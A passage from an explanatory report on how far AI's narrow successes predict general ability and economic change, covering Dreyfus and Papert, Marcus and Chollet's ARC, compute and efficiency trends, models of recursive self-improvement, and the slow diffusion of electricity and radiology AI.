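In the 1960s Dreyfus also claimed that AI showed a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. He inferred that intelligent activities fall into separate kinds, and that digital computers were already close to the limit of what they could do. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, argued in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that Dreyfus had no sensible way of measuring progress. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers, and a reader who relied on it would naturally see early successes and then nothing.

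Papert's favourite example was chess. Dreyfus had emphasised a ten-year-old's victory over a chess program, which Papert said still contained programming errors. While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a newer program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly.

Papert also explained why a healthy field might look stagnant from outside. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes and flew them. Later advances came from specialists in metals or mathematics who could not have built an aeroplane, so an observer who counted only new flying machines would have missed these advances. Dreyfus had made a similar mistake about a robot at MIT that took minutes to pick up a block. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change, and they knew that different equipment could cut the time to a fraction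 of a second.

His best point was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, and never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Dean's experience supports this, since the neural networks he tried in 1990 turned out to need about a million times more computing power.

Yet Papert made the same mistake about neural networks. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of network with one layer of adjustable weights. They proved that such a network cannot do some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of dots in a picture is odd or even, unless it is impractically large. Their intuition was that extending the idea to more layers would be "sterile". Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that almost everyone in AI then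 assumed neural networks were finished.

The brothers also point out that both of the field's early approaches, neural networks and programs that manipulate symbols by rules, had startling successes in the 1950s. Critics objected that each worked on easy problems and that there was no reason to think it would extend to hard ones. Neural networks later led to deep learning, but no one in 1969 could have predicted from the first-step argument alone which approach would do so.

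### The objections to deep learning

Five years after AlexNet, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of the method and suggested that its progress might soon stall. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likened his list to Dreyfus's survey half a century earlier. But Marcus's diagnosis was more precise than Dreyfus's. He thought neural networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but not go beyond the range those examples covered.

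A small experiment he ran in 1997 shows what he meant. He trained networks only on even numbers, written in binary, to return whatever number they received. The networks were then right on some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example.

The reason is that backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight carries. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always 0 during training, and the weights attached to it never changed. The network also learned to keep the last digit of its output at 0. It therefore turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14), whereas a person would have seen the rule at once.

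Marcus found the same weakness in more recent systems. A program that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. When other researchers added one misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. In both cases the systems had a narrower ability than their original scores suggested. Mitchell adds that the names of benchmarks encourage people to overestimate systems in this way. A test with "reading comprehension" in its name covers only a limited version of reading, and systems can often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, so treating a high score as success in "reading" is already an overgeneralisation.

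François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that for machines "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". A machine can become good at chess by a method that is useless for anything else. People have to learn chess, and someone who can learn it can probably learn many other things, so skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in people. Chollet gave this as the reason people find it so natural to generalise from a machine's success in one field.

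He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how skilled it is. Without its weighting terms, his definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

In Chollet's measure of intelligence, generalisation difficulty is high if a task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. The denominator combines the system's prior knowledge with the experience it needed to reach a given level of skill. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet would call the program highly skilled but not very intelligent, because it needed so much experience to reach that skill.

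To measure the difference, he built a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each task, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. Every task has its own rule, so practice on one helps little with the next.

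### What later models overtook

The critics made enough specific statements for later models to test them.

| Statement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Marcus: deep learning has no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition | Language models can use a newly defined word correctly after a single sentence |
| Marcus: it has little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad | Language models answer such questions routinely |
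| Marcus: answering open-ended questions about any text, podcast or video would be a suitably bold challenge | General-purpose models now do this as an everyday task |
| Mitchell: no one yet knows how to capture common sense in machines | Models picked up much of it from text, though nobody designed it in |
| Chollet: AlphaZero has found no use outside board games | DeepMind adapted it in 2022 to find faster ways to multiply matrices |
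| Chollet: no existing machine-learning technique can approach ARC | Models trained to reason at length have nearly saturated its first version, according to *PotARCin* |

Most of these statements described the systems of the day, and Marcus attached "thus far" to most of his ten limits. They were largely accurate when he wrote them. But he also said that common-sense problems lay essentially outside what deep learning was suited to, which turned out to be wrong. Critics since Dreyfus had named common sense as the obstacle, so progress on it should sway a sceptic much more than a win at Go.

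Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and quoted Chollet's 2017 remark that returns were diminishing in vision and speech, the fields where it had done most. The remark was plausible because speech systems were already close to human accuracy on some tests. But the next large advance came in language, so a slowdown in two fields was weak evidence about a third, just as the sceptics say success in one field is weak evidence about others.

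GPT-3 was the first serious test of these objections. Mitchell gave the claim that it was a step towards general intelligence as an example of the first-step fallacy. Ngo (2021), an AI researcher commenting on her paper, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was such a step, because it could pick up a task from a few examples. This was a better reply than pointing to another record score, because critics had said that this ability was missing.

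Some objections still hold. Language models can learn a new word from one sentence, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. They may have overcome the problem in Marcus's 1997 experiment mainly because their training data now cover most of what people write about, so less falls outside it. If so, success should carry over well to fields that people have written about at length, and less well to fields with few records. Strong systems can still fail in unfamiliar situations, as amateurs showed by beating leading Go programs. Marcus also proposed a robot that could put up a tent or build a shelf from instructions, and AI is still weak at manual dexterity.

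Results on ARC suggest the critics were partly right. Its organisers reported that GPT-4o, a much larger successor to GPT-3, solved only about 5% of the tasks in 2024, so making the models bigger had barely helped. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, solved 76%, or 88% with about 170 times as much computing. Researchers had overcome the obstacle with a new method, but one that still relied on deep learning.

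It is less clear whether o3 and its successors acquired skills efficiently. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and that current methods do not carry over robustly from one version of the benchmark to the next. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks, which a high score on the original test cannot show. Chollet's distinction between skill and efficiency therefore remains relevant, even though his remark about what machine learning could not do no longer holds.

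### One board game or a general method?

Chollet's complaint that AlphaZero had no use outside board games continued a dispute that began in 2017 with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky took that program's rapid rise as evidence that a simple, general method can do without accumulated human expertise. Hanson replied that success at one board game is little evidence of generality. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another in a long line of simple tools that outperform people at particular jobs, and he doubted that it was the last tool general AI would need, or even close to the last.

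They disagreed about how many such tools, and how much knowledge of particular fields, a general AI needs. AlphaGo Zero's success could not settle this, because it would have won at Go whichever answer was right.

Language models later gave better evidence, and it partly supports each side. Much of their breadth comes from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought important and AlphaGo Zero did without. But one design with one training method absorbed that knowledge for hundreds of fields at once, whereas Yudkowsky took Hanson to expect that each field would have to be built up separately. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about breadth, although the evidence he used from Go gave him little reason to be confident.

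### Strange intelligence

Dreyfus denied that narrow successes are progress toward general intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and deny that progress in intelligence follows a single path. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different overall scores. They conclude that AI will probably remain "strange", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with surprising errors even in its strongest fields. In their view, it will not advance in stages from narrow to human-level to superhuman intelligence.

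If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, enthusiasts and sceptics in the older debate have both been reasoning badly. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has broad ability, because any link between IQ scores and other abilities exists in humans. Nor does one absurd mistake show that a system lacks general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this second point against Marcus, who had cited image classifiers that could be fooled by tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, but this isn't taken as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

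The best reply accepts that there is no single correct scale and denies that this prevents useful inferences. Suppose one model scores higher than another on every task. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are their scores on task *i*, and *wᵢ* is the positive weight that someone gives the task, then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

whatever the weights are. The choice of weights matters a great deal when one compares an AI system with a person, since each is better at some things. It matters much less when a new model beats its predecessor at nearly everything. People can therefore speak of general progress from one model to the next without agreeing on what "human-level" means.

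This still does not show what a success in mathematics implies about medicine. That inference requires abilities to rise together, which they can do without a single correct scale. Chollet himself uses the example of physical fitness. There is no one right way to weigh running against swimming or throwing, but results in these tests would correlate, so someone who knows a stranger's marathon time can better guess how well the stranger swims. The guess will sometimes be wrong, and the correlation does not extend to challenges very different from these tests, such as surviving on Venus.

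Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Their evidence for weak correlations comes mainly from comparisons between animal species and from a disputed theory of separate human intelligences. But many AI models share the same basic design and much of the same training data, and their developers try to improve them at many tasks at once. Abilities could therefore be more strongly correlated across AI models than across species as different as octopuses and dogs.

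## The case that gains compound

Someone who doubts that abilities rise together can still expect AI to improve in many fields at once. When a system does something impressive, investors and researchers put more money and effort into AI, and much of what this produces is useful far beyond the original task. AlexNet's success, for example, made graphics chips attractive to everyone who trained neural networks, for any purpose.

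The inputs to this process compound, meaning that each gain multiplies the earlier ones, as interest does. Twice the money buys twice as many chips. If each chip is also twice as fast, a developer has four times the computing power. If better methods then halve the computation needed for a given result, the total gain is eightfold. Better data can multiply the gain further.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. US government spending on AI contracts grew almost fivefold over the same years. These increases are what one would expect if success attracts investment, but the totals don't show how much of the growth AlexNet and its successors caused.

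### Measuring the growth

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the training compute of the largest AI systems since AlexNet had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero. A doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, would have produced sevenfold growth. Most of the growth therefore came from developers using more chips and running them for longer. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the pace astoundingly fast. It didn't last, and over the whole decade to 2022 the doubling time was closer to six months.

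Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance requires, is harder to measure, because a new accuracy record may reflect a better method or just more compute. Hernandez and Brown therefore held accuracy fixed. They trained later networks until each matched AlexNet on ImageNet, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed. By 2019 the best needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, somewhat faster than chips had improved.

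The exact factor depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a gain of 30 times instead of 44. The method also misses the largest gains. No earlier system reached AlexNet's accuracy with any amount of compute, so nobody can say how much compute AlexNet itself saved. Efficiency also improved at different speeds in different fields. In translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

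Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the two trends to estimate the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a base year. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000 times, and the efficiency of training to AlexNet's level of performance improved about 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million times. They called this estimate speculative, since the 25 came from image recognition and the 300,000 from systems such as AlphaGo Zero.

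Growth since then has been slower but still very fast. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows five times a year. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, which is slower than during a surge in 2023.

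These two rates cannot both continue indefinitely. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the runs' share of that supply doubles every year, leaving aside any growth that comes from training for longer. A run that used 1% of new chips would need 64% six years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the top companies still have room to expand, but may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, growth in their compute would depend on how fast the world builds chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth to slow by about 2029.

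### What twelve times more compute buys

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, a language model's loss falls as a small power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. One year's progress therefore multiplies the loss by

12^(−0.05) ≈ 0.88

which is a fall of about 12%. Without the gain in efficiency the fall would be 7%. After five years, effective compute has grown about 250,000-fold and the loss has fallen by 46%.

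Later studies subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove and find steeper curves for the rest, with exponents from about 0.09 to 0.15. With those exponents, a year of twelvefold growth removes between 20% and 31% of the reducible loss.

Even a 12% fall in loss can mean a large gain in ability. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, averaged over all the fragments it predicts. A drop of only 0.05 per fragment adds up to 5 over a correct answer of 100 fragments, so the model gives that answer e⁵, or about 150, times its earlier probability. Long tasks magnify small improvements in the same way. Raising an AI system's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

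The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability more directly, by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. At that rate, a twelvefold increase in compute would add about 16 points, which is the gap the paper reports between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its much later Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the best models gaining 14 points a year, close to what the example predicts, although some of the recent gains come from training methods that the 2020 scaling laws did not cover.

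On this index, inputs that multiply every year produce ability that rises by a constant amount each year. Whether ability compounds depends on what an extra point represents. Steady gains in points are compounding gains in usefulness if each point makes a model useful for, say, 10% more work, but not if the points mostly reflect success on harder exam questions.

### Where the efficiency comes from

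The threefold figure in the example comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, and it is very uncertain. Two years later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gave a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. That guess also includes gains from better data and from training done after a model's initial training on text. Several estimates cluster around three or four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree by coincidence, because some measure the cost of training a model and others measure the cost of running one.

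Ho also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have quite similar designs, which is odd if progress is so rapid. The models appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later one should be about a million times more efficient.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much extra compute the older versions needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The researchers multiplied the separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (networks that read text one word at a time) with transformers, and predicted a total factor of 21.7. When they tested all the changes together, the factor was only 7.9. Overlapping improvements do not multiply fully, so multiplying their individual gains overstates the pace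 of progress.

The rest of the answer, they argue, is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. Suppose the loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match the new design, the old one needs compute in proportion to C^(b/a), so the advantage of the new design grows as

C^(b/a − 1)

With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the efficiency gain grows as the fourth root of compute. A developer who uses 10,000 times more compute therefore gets a tenfold larger gain without any new invention.

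Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 350-fold for the largest training runs of 2023. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to the advice from DeepMind's Chinchilla study on how to divide compute between model size and data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could explain.

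If they are right, the twelvefold growth in the example is less secure than it looks, because part of the threefold gain in efficiency depends on compute growing fourfold. A shortage of chips would then slow both. The apparent speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

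The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM results have to be extrapolated to about 100,000 times more compute to reach the models of 2023, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result considerably. Ho adds that models continued to improve in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

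Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had already proposed that explanation in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025). He objected to calling everything that compute does not explain "algorithmic progress". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Princeton student Jerry Han then tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts are not comparable. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

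Most of the gain from data came from choosing text better. The 2019 collection contained web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection was drawn from far more of the web and filtered with a program trained to recognise text that improves models. Filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text as well. Patel and Han also suggest that better designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in small experiments.

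Together, the new recipe and new data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would give 44. Gains do compound, but two separate experiments suggest that they compound less than a simple product implies. Filtering also draws on a finite stock of text, so once developers have picked out the best of the web, further progress has to come from new or artificial data.

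### Compounding without acceleration

A savings account at 5% interest compounds, but its growth rate never rises. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years usually expect progress to accelerate as well as compound. They argue that AI will do AI research, so better AI will speed up further improvements.

Economists use a simple model to work out when this would happen. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by its efficiency, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

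growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps growing but at a falling rate. If research effort R grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of R. A then compounds, but its growth rate does not rise. This roughly describes AI since 2012, as companies hired more people and bought more chips every year.

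Now suppose that AI supplies the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows ten doublings of A, about a thousandfold improvement, assuming β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
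|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

AI does all the research in every row, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If λ is 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within eight years. No real process could do that, so some limit missing from the model would have to slow progress.

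### Estimates of the ratio

λ/β can be estimated from the steady years before automation, when it should equal the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while staff and computing power for research also roughly tripled, which gives a ratio of 1. Epoch AI reports that other published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, the ratio would be about 2.

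But today's AI doesn't supply all the research, so R rises more slowly than A. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their work about four times as fast. That works out to 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The true speed-up is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much such tools help them.

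In the simple model, 9% a point means that R has risen roughly as A^0.6. With a ratio of 1, the feedback has about 0.6 of the strength it would need. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same arithmetic gives 1.2, which is enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the figure. The data are too poor to show which side of the threshold AI is on, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point is becoming more valuable to researchers.

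### Experiments need chips

All of this assumes that AI can supply research effort just by thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work, and only 10% on final training runs.

Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the thinking while the supply of chips stays fixed, R rises only as the square root of A, and acceleration requires λ/β to exceed 2 instead of 1. If instead every new idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra thinking soon adds nothing. Economists have tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, with inconclusive results. A clever researcher can choose better experiments or learn more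 from small ones, but some improvements look good in small experiments and fail in large ones.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two steps each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only doubles efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman similarly said that researchers don't become 100 times more productive when a model writes far more code than a person does, because the work gets held up wherever the model's judgement is weaker.

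The findings of Gundlach and colleagues raise a separate worry. If past efficiency gains needed growing training runs, then researchers deserve less credit for them, and estimates of λ/β are too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows much less in a few months than in a decade, so it can't inflate those measurements by much. Only the companies have the data that would settle this.

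Better data may offer a way around the shortage of chips. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that machine-learning researchers make the kinds of improvements found in his and Han's study, mainly better filtering and artificial text, without expertise in any other field. Automated researchers could presumably make them too, though they would still need compute to check which data helped.

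The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and this loop can contribute to acceleration even if the software loop is too weak by itself. The chip loop is slower because companies have to build factories and power stations. Companies can also get more out of the chips they have. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as fast as raw computing power.

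### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put the question in November to two forecasters who know these arguments well. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. He sees a greater than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

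Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10% to 20%. He said he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about a software-only singularity, in which AI gets better at using a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. He also expects AI to become enormously capable, but without the sudden leap, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

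Both men said the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough to demand serious planning. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if Erdil is right would raise Erdil's probability to 50%. Measurements of how much each new model speeds up research while the supply of chips stays the same might provide such evidence, but AI companies have not published any.

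## The case that broad ability still brings slow change

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI will improve. Others accept that it will improve quickly in many fields but still expect the economy to take decades to change. They usually compare AI to electricity, which had uses almost everywhere but took about forty years to make American factories noticeably more productive.

### Motors, belts and floor plans

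Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who gave the term its usual meaning in a 1995 paper, applied it to technologies that many industries can use, that keep improving, and that make further inventions possible in those industries. Those inventions take time. A better electric motor is of little use to a shirt factory until someone designs a sewing machine around it, and the motor's makers have less reason to improve it until such machines sell. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that both sides tend to invest too little and too late because neither receives all the benefit it creates for the other.

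The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how this worked in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest. But switching to separate motors often required a new building, and an owner whose steam plant still ran well had no reason to scrap it.

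Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery, and they passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David credited electric motors with about half of the speed-up.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. A firm whose 100 employees make 100 units a year might move ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output would fall to 90 units and measured productivity by 10%, even though the firm was building something valuable. If the firm made 125 units once the ten returned to production, measured productivity would be 25% above its starting point. Both measurements leave out the redesign, which is an output while the firm is creating it and an input once the firm uses it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson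 call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise measured American productivity at the end of 2017 by about 16%.

Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI achieves little, since firms may still be reorganising around it. They are also no evidence of a coming boom, because productivity also dips when firms reorganise around a useless technology.

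### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because each advance has to pass through several stages. The table takes the stages from the summary in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, and the speed limits from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

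| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products, such as AI code editors | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms choose to use the products | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
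| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Reorganisation and legal reform are slow |

AlexNet and AlphaZero belong in the top row. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these successes can show how broad AI's abilities are but reveal very little about when most people will feel the effects.

Their figures on use show how wide the gap between the rows can be. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, in effect assuming that AI makes those hours a quarter more productive. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. But they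 also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so some barriers to adoption are product flaws that a company can fix quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it allows for rapid progress in capabilities. This is consistent, but it means nobody can test the thesis against benchmark results. They did name one development, self-improving AI, that would make them more likely to be wrong. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. They also thought it would matter less than others believed, because many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, where a better design cannot remove them.

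By November 2026 their position on this had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take self-improvement seriously, and they announce a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. They now also criticise people who name a bottleneck without looking for ways to ease it. For example, clinical trials would delay an AI-designed drug by years, so they want to know how to make trials faster.

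Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check easily and reliably, and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use verifiable tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence of a gap, but one round of papers cannot show that the gap is growing. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which could show whether it is.

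David's history of electricity explains why a technology that works might still change little for decades. The chasm is a different kind of argument because it concerns what AI cannot yet do, and a further breakthrough could close it.

### Ten years of radiology

Radiology seemed an ideal profession for AI to take over. Radiologists work from digital images, and much of their work is the pattern recognition at which deep learning first succeeded. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

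The image models soon did well on tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that in 2017 detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared over 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that some current systems also measure tumours, flag urgent scans and draft preliminary interpretations.

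Demand for radiologists rose anyway. The table below shows American figures. The figures on training posts come from Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), the one on AI use comes from Mousa, and the rest come from Quiroz-Gutierrez.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | About 10% more than ten years ago |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
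| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Training posts in diagnostic radiology | 1,241 in 2026, 31 more than in 2025 |
| Share of training posts filled | 97.6% in 2026, 98.4% in 2025 |
| Caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Radiologists using AI at all | 48%, by a 2024 estimate |

Part of the explanation is that the models were less capable than their test scores suggested. Most detect a single finding in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

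Doctors also work differently when software helps them. Early programs for reading mammograms did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors used them on about 74% of American mammograms. A study of 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many in the first group apparently assumed that a film without a prompt was clean.

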